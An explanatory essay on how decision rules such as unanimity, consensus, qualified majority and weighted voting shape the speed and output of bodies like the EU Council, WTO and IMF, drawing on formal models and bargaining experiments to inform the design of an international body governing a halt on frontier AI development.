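# How voting rules affect the speed and output of international organizations, and what this implies for a body governing an AI halt

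## What decision rules are and what counts as decisiveness

An international organization is a body that states set up by treaty to act together on a subject such as trade, lending or nuclear safeguards. Its members meet in councils and boards to decide on proposals. The decision rule is the formal requirement a proposal must meet to be adopted, such as the consent of every member or the votes of two thirds of them. Political scientists and economists study decision rules because the same governments may adopt a proposal under one rule and fail to adopt it under another.

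A halt on frontier AI development, meaning the training of the most capable models, would probably need an international body with the power to extend, tighten or lift it. The body's founders would have to choose a decision rule, and this research could inform that choice. A rule that makes decisions easier also makes mistaken ones easier, whether to lift the halt too early or to prolong it for no good reason.

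### The rules

Unanimity gives each member a veto. The Council of the European Union, made up of one minister from each of the 27 member states, requires unanimity for subjects that governments regard as sensitive. According to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*, these include foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the EU's long-term budget and the harmonisation of indirect taxes. A state can abstain without blocking a decision. The treaty of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has stricter wording. Under its *Article 29*, ministers normally decide by three quarters of the membership, but an issue of critical importance to a member's national well-being requires every member to vote in favour.

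Consensus resembles unanimity, but nobody votes. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, a decision passes if no member present at the meeting formally objects. Van den Bossche's *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making* takes this definition from a footnote to the WTO's founding agreement. An absent member therefore cannot block a decision, and a delegate who dislikes a text can let it pass by keeping quiet, which is easier than voting for it. But a single formal objection is enough to block a decision. In February 2025, a small group of members blocked a request by 66 others to bring an agreement on electronic commerce into WTO law.

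Under a simple majority, more than half the votes suffice. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safeguards, decides most questions this way. Under the IAEA's statute, each governor has one vote and a decision needs a majority of those present and voting, or two thirds when it sets the amount of the budget. The board has 35 seats and a quorum of two thirds, so 24 governors can hold a valid meeting and 13 of them can carry a decision. The EU Council instead counts its simple majority against its whole membership, so a decision needs 14 of 27 votes. It uses this rule mostly for procedural matters, such as its own rules.

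Qualified majority voting (QMV) sets the threshold at a stated share above one half. The EU Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation this way. Under the current rule, as described in the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, at least 55% of member states (now 15 of 27) must vote in favour, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking group must include at least four states. Otherwise Germany, France and Italy could block a text alone, since together they hold well over 35% of the population. The four-state requirement also means that a text opposed by only three states passes even if the other 24 represent less than 65% of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

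The thresholds differ in two cases. When a proposal comes from neither the European Commission nor the High Representative, the EU's foreign-policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72% (20 of 27) and the population condition does not change. When some states have opted out of a policy, such as the euro, the percentages apply only to the participating states, and a blocking group needs one more state than the minimum required to represent over 35% of their combined population.

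The "Ioannina compromise" lets EU governments delay a vote on a text they oppose but cannot block. According to CVCE, a documentation centre on European integration, they can have the vote postponed if they reach 55% of either the number of states or the population required for a blocking minority. By population, that is a little over 19% of the EU. The Council then keeps looking for a solution "within a reasonable time", so timing depends partly on negotiation even when the voting rule sets exact percentages.

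Weighted voting is a separate rule that sets how much each member's vote counts. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, each member has a number of basic votes plus one vote for each 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) of its quota, which also determines its contribution. By the IMF's figures, this gave the United States 421,961 votes and Tuvalu 755 in the early 2010s. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, puts the current US share at 16.49% among 191 members. The Board of Governors, the IMF's highest body, usually needs 50% of the votes to pass a decision, but 85% on some important issues. The other members together hold 83.51%, so the 85% threshold gives the United States a veto on those issues.

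Petróczy also calculated how much influence the weights confer, using the Banzhaf index, which is a member's share of all the cases in which one member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. At a 50% threshold the United States scores 23.26%, far above its share of the votes. At 85% it scores 2.91%, the same as Japan, China and Germany, because few coalitions can reach that threshold and those that do can rarely lose a large member and still win. The index unrealistically treats every combination of members as equally likely, but the general point still holds that a high enough threshold removes most of the extra influence the weights were meant to give larger members.

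Members can seldom change a decision rule by an easier procedure than the rule itself. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu 2026) shows that every submission in the WTO's current reform debate affirms consensus, though a growing number also ask to qualify or bypass it. Australia argues that no legal change is necessary, because the founding agreement already provides for a vote when consensus fails and the veto is therefore a matter of practice. Rewriting the consensus rule, however, requires acceptance by all members. Two thirds of them can submit an amendment for acceptance, but a single government can then block it indefinitely. EU governments can move a subject from unanimity to QMV without a new treaty only if all of them agree and no national parliament objects. The IMF does not require unanimity, but an amendment still needs acceptance by three fifths of the members,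 together holding 85% of the voting power, according to its *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*.

### How an EU proposal becomes law

Much of the evidence on the speed of decisions comes from the EU, where the Council uses different voting rules for different subjects and keeps dated records of decisions under each rule. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an almost exclusive right to propose EU laws. Each proposal names its legal basis, the treaty article that empowers the EU to act on the subject, and that article fixes the voting rule. Proposals to align product standards across the single market usually rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires QMV in the Council, while proposals to harmonise value-added tax rest on Article 113, which requires unanimity.

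The treaty's *Institutional and Financial Provisions* distinguish two kinds of legislative procedure. In the ordinary procedure, the Council and the directly elected European Parliament adopt a law jointly. In special procedures, which apply "in the specific cases provided for by the Treaties", one of the two adopts the law and the other only participates. The European Parliament's *List of legal bases* names the articles that lead to the ordinary procedure. The Commission cannot choose an article just because its decision rule is easier, since the EU's Court of Justice can annul a law that rests on the wrong article. Researchers can therefore identify the rule from the day of the proposal, but because the rule depends on the subject, its effect is hard to isolate. If tax proposals take longer than product standards, the reason may be the unanimity requirement or the subject itself.

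On the ordinary track, the proposal goes to Parliament and the Council at the same time. In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points first, then the member states' ambassadors, meeting as a committee called Coreper, handle the political ones. Only ministers vote on the law, but ambassadors may indicate how their ministers intend to vote, so the government holding the Council's rotating presidency can tell whether a majority exists. The presidency normally calls the vote. Meanwhile, Parliament prepares its position in committee.

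The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes a process of up to three rounds, called readings. At first reading, which has no time limit, Parliament adopts a position and the Council either accepts it, which passes the law, or sends back amendments. At second reading, each institution has three months, which can be extended to four. If they still disagree, a conciliation committee drawn from both tries to write a joint text. Most of the bargaining happens in informal meetings between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which EU officials call trilogues. More than 85% of the laws made under this procedure pass at first reading or early in the second, and the European Parliament reports that no file needed conciliation in the 2019–2024 term.

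The Commission keeps some control after it has sent its text. Ministers can accept a Commission proposal by QMV, but outside the conciliation stage and a few budgetary cases they can amend it against the Commission's will only by unanimity. The Commission can alter the text at any time until the Council acts. A compromise the Commission supports therefore needs votes from far fewer governments than one it opposes.

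### Three measures of decisiveness

Decisiveness is how readily a body turns proposals into decisions. Researchers measure it by the share of proposals that the body adopts, by the time from proposal to adoption, or by the volume of output, usually the number of decisions in a year. The three can point in different directions. Take three invented organizations over the same ten years:

| Organization | Proposals | Decisions | Share adopted | Average time to adoption |
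|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 9 | 90% | 20 months |
| East | 40 | 24 | 60% | 14 months |
| South | 12 | 6 | 50% | 4 months |

North has the highest adoption rate, East the largest output and South the shortest delay. Suppose North's secretariat puts forward only texts that every government has already accepted in private. Its 90% adoption rate then reflects cautious drafting and leaves out the proposals that were dropped in private. East's 24 decisions may be large or trivial, and its members could raise the total by splitting one regulation into four.

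South's average delay is the most misleading, because it leaves out undecided proposals. Its members passed six easy proposals in four months each and left six hard ones undecided. If they adopt one of the hard ones after 60 months, the average delay rises from four months to twelve, so South looks slower even though it has decided more. Statisticians deal with this through survival analysis, a family of methods that study the time until an event and also use the cases still pending.

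Published figures can have the same gap. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) gives an average of 13 months for EU legislative files completed at first reading between July 2019 and December 2022. That average excludes any file on which the Council was stuck throughout the period. The 85% above is likewise a share of the laws that passed, so it doesn't show how many proposals failed.

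A fourth number, often reported with these three, depends only on the voting rule. The sociologist James Coleman's "power of the body to act" is the share of all possible coalitions that could pass a proposal. A body with *n* members has 2ⁿ possible coalitions. A threshold of 50% gives about one half. In Petróczy's calculations for the IMF, a threshold of 58% gives 26.16%, and 60% gives 20.48%. Under unanimity, only the coalition of all members can pass a proposal, so the value is 1/2ⁿ, or about one in 134 million for the 27 states of the EU. For the EU's qualified majority, Petróczy and Csató (2026) calculate 13.2% in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*.

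The 13.2% figure is the chance that an EU proposal would pass if each government voted by coin toss. It doesn't estimate the actual chance, because governments negotiate a text before they vote on it and, as Petróczy and Csató argue, their preferences are similar rather than independent. The figure is useful for comparing thresholds within one body, but it doesn't reflect what the members want or what the proposal is.

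### Why none of this measures quality

A harmful decision raises the adoption rate as much as a good one. Imagine a body that faces ten sound proposals and ten harmful ones. It adopts nine sound and four harmful proposals under simple majority, but only four sound ones under unanimity. Unanimity lowers the adoption rate from 65% to 20%, but it leaves members better off if each harmful decision does more than 1.25 times as much damage as a sound one does good. If mistakes do little damage and can be reversed, majority rule is better. The adoption rates are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which rule to prefer, and neither can delay or the volume of decisions.

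The measures also leave out what happens after a decision is adopted. Charles Michel, while president of the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet, granted that unanimity slows and sometimes prevents foreign policy decisions, but he defended it on the grounds that it gives all 27 countries a lasting commitment to what they have agreed. Counting decisions cannot show whether governments do carry out unanimous ones more faithfully. Petróczy and Csató do not claim that a higher power to act is preferable, since a body in which many different coalitions can win may also be less stable.

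## What formal models predict about voting thresholds and deadlock

Formal models assume what each member wants and calculate which proposals would pass under each decision rule. A modeller can change the rule while keeping members' preferences fixed, a comparison that is rarely possible with EU records.

### The gridlock interval

A simple formal model represents policy as a point on a line, for example from loose regulation on the left to strict regulation on the right. Each member has a favourite point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. The gridlock interval is the range of positions where the status quo, the policy already in force, survives because no coalition large enough under the voting rule agrees to change it.

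Schulz and König, in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, illustrate deadlock under unanimity with a council of seven. The members' preferred policies lie at points 1 to 7 on a line, and the status quo is at 2.5. Members 3 to 7 want to move it to the right, and members 1 and 2 to the left. Nothing changes under unanimity, because at least one member opposes any move. The same holds for any status quo between 1 and 7. All seven will vote to move it only if it lies outside that range, say at 0.

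If five votes are enough, a policy at 2.5 can move to 3 with the votes of members 3 to 7, and a policy at 5.5 can move to 5 with the votes of members 1 to 5. A policy at 3.5 cannot move, because only four members want to go right and three want to go left. The gridlock interval therefore shrinks from 1–7 to 3–5. If six votes were required, it would run from 2 to 6, and with four it would be the single point 4, the middle member's favourite.

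Wider disagreement enlarges the interval. If the distance between neighbouring members grows by half, the interval's width increases from 2 to 3 under the five-vote rule and from 6 to 9 under unanimity. Schulz and König add that the interval grows only if the two members at its ends move apart. If only member 7 moves, to position 12, the interval under unanimity becomes 1–12, but under the five-vote rule it stays at 3–5 because the others can outvote member 7. A change of government in one country can therefore deadlock a body that needs unanimity without affecting one that has a lower voting threshold.

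A second body with a veto can widen the interval too. If a law also needs the consent of a parliament whose middle member sits at 6.5, the five-vote interval widens from 3–5 to 3–6.5. Schulz and König expect this in the EU because they judge the European Parliament to be more pro-integration than any member government.

### From deadlock to delay

In this model, the members know each other's preferences and vote once, and the policy either changes immediately or stays as it is. Because the model explains deadlock but not delay, Schulz and König have to assume that decisions take longer when the gridlock interval is wider.

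Their reason is that real governments do not give up when the model predicts they will. If the status quo is just to the right of member 3, members 4 to 7 want to move it further right but are one vote short. They can offer member 3 money, a concession on another issue or a promise of later support. Such deals can rescue a proposal, but they take time to negotiate and are unnecessary when members broadly agree.

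Schulz and König call this a conjecture and say that few existing models predict how long a decision takes. The conjecture could be wrong if members dropped hopeless proposals, because a wide interval would then reduce the number of decisions without delaying those that pass. Their analysis of more than 5,000 EU proposals, which includes those still pending, supports the conjecture.

### The chance that a proposal passes

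Finding a gridlock interval requires knowing members' positions, and the founders of an organization usually don't know what those will be on future questions. Decision probability, the share of all possible coalitions that are winning, can be calculated without them. Coleman called this measure the power of a body to act, and *Nice Try* (Baldwin, Berglöf and colleagues, 2001) calls it passage probability. *Nice Try* argues that it is best to model each vote as the toss of a fair coin, because nobody can list every future proposal and each government's position on it.

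The calculation also works when members are more likely to vote yes than no. If each of 15 members independently supports a proposal with probability *p*, the proposal passes under unanimity with probability *p*¹⁵. If 12 votes suffice, the probability of passing is the sum of the probabilities of exactly 12, 13, 14 and 15 yes votes. The probability of exactly *m* yes votes is the number of ways to pick *m* members out of 15, multiplied by *p*ᵐ(1 − *p*)¹⁵⁻ᵐ.

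| Votes required (of 15) | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (unanimity) | 0.003% | 3.5% | 20.6% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 64.8% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| 8 (simple majority) | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

In a 15-member body where each member is 90% likely to agree, a unanimity rule blocks about four proposals in five. For an even chance of passing, each member would have to be about 95.5% likely to agree. When support is high, the first few reductions in the threshold help the most. At *p* = 0.9, lowering it from 15 votes to 12 raises the chance of passing by 74 percentage points, while lowering it from 12 to 10 adds only five.

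### When votes depend on one another

Governments often have similar preferences, which changes these figures. Suppose three quarters of proposals are uncontroversial and each member supports them with probability 0.95, while the rest are contested and each member supports them with probability 0.35. Average support is still 0.8, but unanimity now passes 35% of proposals instead of 3.5%, because all members often support the uncontroversial ones. A 12-vote rule passes 75% instead of 65%. A 10-vote rule passes 75% instead of 94%, because most contested proposals get fewer than ten votes. The gap between unanimity and the 10-vote rule falls from 90 percentage points to about 40. If all members always voted alike, every rule would pass 80%.

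Hosli, Plechanovová and Kaniovski (2018), in *Vote Probabilities, Thresholds and Actor Preferences*, built a model of this kind for the EU Council. It treats each government's vote as the toss of a biased coin, with tosses correlated according to the political family of the prime minister's party. They grouped governments into blocs because modelling 27 states separately would need at least 352 parameters. They conclude that the Council looks less able to act if votes are treated as fair coin tosses than if governments are assumed to lean towards voting with the majority. Published voting records support the assumption of such a lean, since yes votes far outnumber no votes and governments' votes are strongly correlated.

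Those records come from the end of a negotiation, though. By then, governments have already rewritten or dropped texts that would have failed, and a government that expects to lose may vote yes anyway. Because the voting rule partly produces the high share of yes votes, that share can't simply be used in the model as a measure of what members originally wanted. Hosli and colleagues accept that the fair coin is still the right assumption for someone designing a voting rule without knowing what the members will want.

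### The EU Council before and after the Nice treaty

EU leaders agreed the Treaty of Nice in December 2000, when the EU had 15 members and 12 more countries were negotiating to join. One of its aims was to keep the enlarged Council able to act. Baldwin and colleagues calculated the fair-coin probability that a proposal passes by qualified majority, for each past size of the Council and for the planned one of 27, which then included the United Kingdom:

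| Council | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 6 members | 21.9% |
| 9 members | 14.7% |
| 10 members | 13.7% |
| 12 members | 9.8% |
| 15 members | 7.8% |
| 15 members, Nice rules | 8.2% |
| 27 members, old rules | 2.5% |
| 27 members, Nice rules | 2.1% |

By this measure the reform left the enlarged Council slightly worse off than no reform at all. The Nice rules gave large states more weight, which makes winning coalitions easier to form, but they also raised the threshold from 71% to 74% of the weighted votes. With the new weights and the old threshold, 3.5% of possible coalitions would have won, so the higher threshold removed 40% of the winning coalitions. The treaty also required a winning coalition to include at least half the member states and 62% of the population, but only 23 of the roughly 2.7 million coalitions with enough votes failed either condition.

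*The Draft Constitutional Treaty's Voting Reform Dilemma* (Baldwin and Widgren, 2003) tests simpler rules for a Council of 27 members, with one threshold for the share of states and another for the share of population. The chance that a proposal passes is 35.8% with both thresholds at 50%, 8.5% with both at 60%, and 1.6% with both at 70%. The thresholds also matter more as membership grows. With both at 60%, the chance falls from 13.1% with 25 members to 8.5% with 27. Under simple majority the chance stays at about one half, because every coalition that can win by voting yes could also block by voting no. When the threshold is above one half, new members add more blocking coalitions than winning ones.

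This effect of size depends on the fair-coin assumption. If each member instead votes yes with probability 0.9, doubling the body from 15 to 30 members while keeping the 80% threshold of the 12-of-15 rule raises the chance of passing from 94.4% to 97.4%. This is because the share of yes votes in a larger group tends to be closer to its average, which here is above the threshold. Under unanimity, the same growth lowers the chance from 20.6% to 4.2%. Adding members always makes passage less likely under unanimity, but under a qualified majority it does so only if average support is below the threshold or not far above it.

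König and Bräuninger found a similar decline in *From an ever-growing towards an ever-slower Union?*. They set the chance of passing a law by qualified majority in 1986, with 12 members, at 100. It fell to 79 with 15 members and to 30 with 27 members under the Nice rules, or to 19 if Parliament also had to approve the law. The figures of Baldwin and colleagues imply an index of about 21 for 27 members, compared with König and Bräuninger's 30. The absolute chances for 1986 also differ, at 9.8% for Baldwin and colleagues and half that, 4.9%, for König and Bräuninger, because König and Bräuninger also require the Commission's consent.

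Another approach uses estimated positions instead of assuming that governments vote at random. König and Bräuninger (2004), in *Accession and Reform of the European Union*, placed 25 governments on two dimensions of farm policy, using each country's wealth per head and the share of farming in its economy. They then computed the set of policies that no qualified majority could change, which is the two-dimensional version of the gridlock interval. Enlargement made gridlock more likely under the Nice rules. The thresholds that the EU uses now shrank the set modestly, and an earlier draft, which required a simple majority of states and 60% of the population, would have shrunk it more. The positions are inferred from economic data and cover only one policy area.

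The Council did not slow down as much as one might expect from the Nice figures. Hosli and colleagues cite two studies that found no significant slowdown after the 2004 enlargement. Members can also change a rule that no longer works. Petróczy and Csató's figure for the present rule, which took effect in 2014, is 13.2%, higher than the figure for the Council of 12. SIEPS's *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* concludes that past enlargements have generally improved the EU's capacity to decide because they prompted treaty reforms.

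### Decision costs and the cost of being outvoted

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock argue that the best voting threshold for a member is the one that minimizes the sum of two costs, which they define in chapter 6, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. External costs are the harm a member expects from decisions that others take against its wishes. They fall as the rule requires more votes and reach zero under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to get enough members to agree, plus the value of agreements that are never reached. They rise with the number of votes required, most steeply near unanimity.

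Invented figures for a seven-member body show how this works:

| Votes required | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if external costs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 8 | 38 | 68 |
| 5 | 18 | 14 | 32 | 50 |
| 6 | 8 | 26 | 34 | 42 |
| 7 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The best rule is initially five votes. It rises to six if being outvoted does twice as much harm, and to unanimity if it does five times as much. Buchanan and Tullock accordingly recommend stricter rules for decisions that could take away rights or property than for other decisions. They find no reason within this framework to single out simple majority.

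The voting rule also affects whether members hand over a subject at all, because they may reject a threshold that is too low or too high. With the original figures, a member for whom acting alone costs 45 would accept any rule except unanimity. With doubled external costs, it would accept only the six-vote rule.

Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity because each member's consent becomes indispensable, which gives every member an incentive to hold out for a larger share of the gains. A body of 15 that needs any eight votes needs the same number as a body of eight that requires unanimity. But in the larger body, the coalition can replace a member who asks for too much with one of the seven members outside it. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that less-than-unanimous rules lower decision costs mainly because they make members replaceable.

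Buchanan and Tullock's argument gives the direction of the two curves but not their height, so it cannot be used to find the right threshold for any real body. It also assumes that members choose the rule before they know which side they will be on. States that expect to lose every vote will insist on a veto, and states that expect to win have little reason to grant it. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance for a society with such lasting divisions if one side already dominates when the rules are written.

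### What the models leave out

Side payments can break a deadlock even when the status quo lies inside the gridlock interval. In the seven-member example, with the status quo at 2, a move to 4 brings the policy two steps closer to members 4 to 7, takes it two steps further from members 1 and 2, and leaves it as far from member 3 as before. If each step is worth the same amount of money to everyone, the winners gain 8 and the losers lose 4. The winners could therefore compensate the losers in full, and even a body that requires unanimity could adopt the change. But the prospect of compensation gives every member a reason to exaggerate its objections.

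The gridlock interval shows whether a policy can change but not where it will end up, which also depends on who controls the agenda. Suppose the status quo is at 0 and one official, who prefers 7, has the sole right to make proposals, with no amendments allowed. Under unanimity, the official needs the vote of member 1, who will accept nothing beyond 2. If five votes are required, the deciding vote belongs to member 3, who will accept anything short of 6. If four are required, it belongs to member 4, and the official can get 7. A lower threshold therefore gives more power to whoever writes the proposals. Baldwin and Widgren suggest this is one reason governments rejected the 50–50 rule in the 1996 and 2000 treaty negotiations, since it would have given the Commission so many possible majorities to choose from.

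In these models the members also vote once and never meet again. Real governments expect to need each other's votes again, so they may accept a text they dislike in return for later support, or avoid outvoting a partner who would remember it. Expecting future votes can also make a government more stubborn, if it wants a reputation for holding out.

Finally, Buchanan and Tullock assume that members have to stay in the group, but states can withdraw from an organization or stop taking part. In the 1960s, under its "empty chair" policy, France boycotted meetings of the European Economic Community because it refused to accept majority decisions. According to Baldwin and colleagues, the other five governments gave in to avert a crisis that threatened the community's existence. The resulting Luxembourg compromise of 1966 changed no treaty article and was not legally binding, but the Council decided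 mostly by unanimity for the next two decades, even where the treaty allowed a majority vote.

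## Laboratory experiments on unanimity and majority rule

Laboratory experiments avoid the main problem with EU records, which is that the voting rule depends on the subject. Experimenters assign each group to majority rule or unanimity and give every group the same question.

The experiments are of two kinds, and unanimity has different effects in each. In some, members divide money, and each wants a larger share. In others, all members want the same outcome, but each has different information about how to reach it.

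### Dividing money

Most of the experiments with real money use a bargaining game that Baron and Ferejohn published in 1989. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg 2013), 48 Oxford students played it in groups of three. One member proposes a division of £20 and all three vote. If the proposal fails, the pot shrinks by 10% and a randomly chosen member makes the next proposal. Half the students played under majority rule (two votes) and half under unanimity. They played 15 games with changing partners and were paid for one of them. The average student earned £10.30, including a £4 show-up fee.

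Standard theory predicts no delay under either rule. After a failed vote £18 remains, and since all three members are in the same position, each can expect £6. A proposer who offers others £6, or a little more, should therefore get their votes at once. The proposer needs to pay only one other member under majority rule, keeping about £14, but must pay both under unanimity, keeping about £8.

The students did not behave quite like this. Many first proposals failed, and more failed under unanimity. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports the same result from a second experiment with 101 students. Groups of three divided £20, groups of seven divided £50, and the pot halved after each failed vote.

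| Group | Loss per failed vote | First proposals passed, majority | First proposals passed, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members (2013) | 10% | 87% | 70% |
| 3 members (2014) | 50% | 88% | 74% |
| 7 members (2014) | 50% | 75% | 67% |

The evidence for the gap is weaker than the number of votes suggests. The second experiment had only eight sessions, and the effect of unanimity is significant only at the 10% level once Miller and Vanberg allow for students in the same session influencing each other. Making delay five times as expensive hardly changed the passage rates in groups of three, though this comparison is between two separate experiments.

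Unanimity protected the weakest member. In the last ten games of the 2013 experiment, more than three quarters of proposals under majority rule gave one member nothing, while almost every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30% of the pot. This protection cost groups a modest amount. Counting only first-round failures, they lost an average of 60 pence of their £20 under unanimity and 26 pence under majority rule. With a pot that halves, the same calculation gives losses of £2.60 and £1.20.

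### The holdout mechanism

Buchanan and Tullock expected indispensable members to hold out for more. Miller and Vanberg found a higher rejection rate under unanimity in their first experiment and explain it by what a member risks in refusing. Suppose the £20 proposal fails and everyone then plays as the theory predicts:

| Role in the second round | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | £12.60 | £7.20 |
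| Member whose vote the proposer buys | £5.40 | £5.40 |
| Member left out | £0 | nobody is left out |

Each member can expect an average of £6 under both rules. But under majority rule a member who refuses has a one-in-three chance of getting nothing, while under unanimity the worst outcome is £5.40. A cautious member will therefore accept a mediocre offer under majority rule that they would refuse under unanimity.

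In the 2013 experiment, students rejected 64% of offers of about 30% of the pot, the predicted level, under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. They accepted about 90% of higher offers under both rules. In the 22 cases that Miller and Vanberg could follow into a second round, the refused offers averaged 28% of the pot and the next offers to the same members averaged 32%. Because the pot had shrunk by £2, the average offer rose by only 16 pence, from £5.60 to £5.76.

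The second experiment casts doubt on how general this finding is. In groups of seven, members who were offered something, but less than an equal share, accepted 75% of the time under unanimity and only 51% under majority rule, the opposite of what holding out would produce. Some members may consent because they don't want to be the one who blocks the deal, a possibility Miller and Vanberg had raised in their first paper. In groups of three, they again found some sign of tougher voting under unanimity, but only with one of their two definitions of a low offer.

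Unanimity still produced more failures in groups of seven, because six people besides the proposer had to agree. Each of them voted yes 91% of the time, so only 57% of proposals would have passed if their votes had been independent. In fact, 67% passed, probably because a fair proposal tends to win everyone over and a greedy one tends to lose several votes at once. Under unanimity, proposers also asked for more in larger groups, on average 1.28 times an equal share in groups of seven and 1.07 times in groups of three.

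The gap between unanimity and majority rule was 14 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven, and the difference between those two gaps is too uncertain to interpret. These results therefore don't support Buchanan and Tullock's expectation that the extra burden of unanimity grows with group size.

### One member with a veto

Some bodies decide by majority but give particular members a veto, as the United Nations Security Council does. In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) used the same kind of bargaining game to compare three-member committees with and without a veto player. The pot shrank by either 5% or 50% after a failed vote. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide. The veto also made proposing more profitable, and the members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member who had one.

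Miller and Vanberg report that the veto player received a larger share both when proposing and when only voting. This fits the holdout account. Only the veto player is indispensable, so the other two members compete to be the partner whose vote completes the majority.

A veto player's advantage can grow over time if each decision stays in force until the next one. Suppose a veto player has 40 out of 100 and two other members have 30 each. The veto player proposes a split of 60, 40 and 0, and the second member votes for it. The third member, who now has nothing, will then vote for a split of 90, 0 and 10. This example assumes that members look only one step ahead. In *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, Nunnari uses a formal model to show that the veto player ends up with nearly everything however patient the members are. Patience and limits on the veto player's chances to propose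 only slow the process.

### Pooling information

Sometimes members agree on what they want but disagree about the facts. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, studied this situation with 864 participants at the University of Bonn, in groups of nine. A computer picked a red or a blue jar at random. Each member privately saw one ball from it, and the group then voted on the jar's colour without discussion. Every member earned 100 points if the group was right and 10 if it was wrong, so nobody could gain by holding out.

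Bouton and colleagues compared unanimity, simple majority, and majority rule with a veto in groups of nine choosing between red, the status quo, and blue. Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine members voted for it. Under majority rule with a veto, members could vote blue, vote red or veto blue, and blue won if it had more votes than red and nobody vetoed it.

They also varied how informative a single ball was. In the first version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour, so each ball was weak evidence and the majority colour was the best guess. In the second, the blue jar held 99 blue balls and one red, and the red jar held 70 blue and 30 red, so a single red ball almost proved that the jar was red. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25 of 50 rounds.

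| Rule | Every ball is a weak hint | One red ball is near proof |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Majority with veto, reworded | 36.3% | 15.7% |

When each ball was only a weak hint about the jar's color, unanimity did badly. It was wrong 38% of the time, while always answering red would have been wrong half the time. Almost all its errors were failures to choose blue when blue was right, because members who saw a red ball could express doubt only by blocking the decision, and 47% of them did. According to the model, they should have blocked only 23% of the time, because a blocking vote matters only when the other eight have all voted blue, which is itself evidence that the jar is blue.

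Under the veto rule, members who saw a red ball could vote red without blocking, and 94.5% did. In the second version, one member seeing a red ball should have been enough to settle the decision, and simple majority did badly because the group could outvote that member. Unanimity and the veto rule performed about equally well in that version.

The last row of the table shows that the veto rule's advantage is fragile. Bouton and colleagues kept the rule but relabeled the options "blue", "abstain" and "red", so that a vote for red now blocked. When balls were weak hints, the share of members with a red ball who blocked rose from 2% to 28%, and errors almost tripled. The EU uses a version of this procedure, called constructive abstention, in foreign policy. A veto rule seems to work best when blocking is clearly separate from voting no.

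Bouton and colleagues conclude that bodies that use unanimity would do better with majority rule and a veto. They argue that members who oppose a change for private reasons don't change the comparison, because they can block under either rule. The ban on discussion matters more, because a delegate who can speak before voting can report a doubt and still vote yes, which would remove some of unanimity's disadvantage.

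### Chosen rules and missing compromises

Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, let groups choose their own voting rule. Groups tended to pick less restrictive rules when decisions were costly to reach and being outvoted did little harm, as Buchanan and Tullock's theory predicts. Groups with less restrictive rules also earned more. But cooperative groups may be more likely to choose less restrictive rules and better at making money, so the higher earnings are weaker evidence of the rules' effect than they would be if the experimenters had assigned the rules.

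Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, replaced the students with copies of a language model. Each copy represented one of three groups, and one copy chose the only plan put to a vote. In 12 games the groups' interests conflicted, though each game included one plan that would have benefited all of them. Ali ran each game twice under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and every one left one group worse off than no deal. Under unanimity, two of 24 passed, and both benefited all three groups.

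The vetoes in Ali's games were attempts to avoid a loss, not to get a better deal. In a follow-up of 60 games under unanimity with a different model, the representative who stood to lose always asked beforehand for a plan that would benefit everyone, and the proposer usually offered something else. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, agreements rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. Voters approved every offer that benefited them all, and the representative facing a loss rejected every offer that would have harmed its group. Someone who saw only the votes would blame the member who blocked, although the proposer had ignored a workable compromise. The study is a small, single-author preprint about language models, so it cannot show how often human negotiators make the same mistake.

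### From students to governments

The experiments are evidence that the voting rule itself changes which proposals pass and who benefits, which is hard to establish from EU records. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is among governments. In the money game, all three members want a deal because any positive share is better than never agreeing. Governments often prefer the existing policy to any change on offer, so a policy inside the gridlock interval can survive under unanimity without anyone holding out for more.

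The students also answered to nobody. A minister has to defend an agreement in parliament and in the press, and may gain support at home by refusing, whereas a student who refused usually lost money. A minister can also make a threat to hold out more believable by claiming that parliament will reject a weak deal. These pressures suggest that governments hold out more often than the students did. But governments can trade favours, which the students could not do because the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every game.

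Bargaining also depends on what each member can get without a deal. A student who blocked every deal left with little more than the fee, but some governments can do well alone. Suppose one of the three members could earn £9 elsewhere. Under unanimity, the other two would have to give that member at least £9 of the £20. Under majority rule, they could leave it out and take £10 each, but only if the £20 would still be available without it. If the members are dividing a fish stock and the excluded member owns the largest fleet, outvoting it may leave very little to divide.

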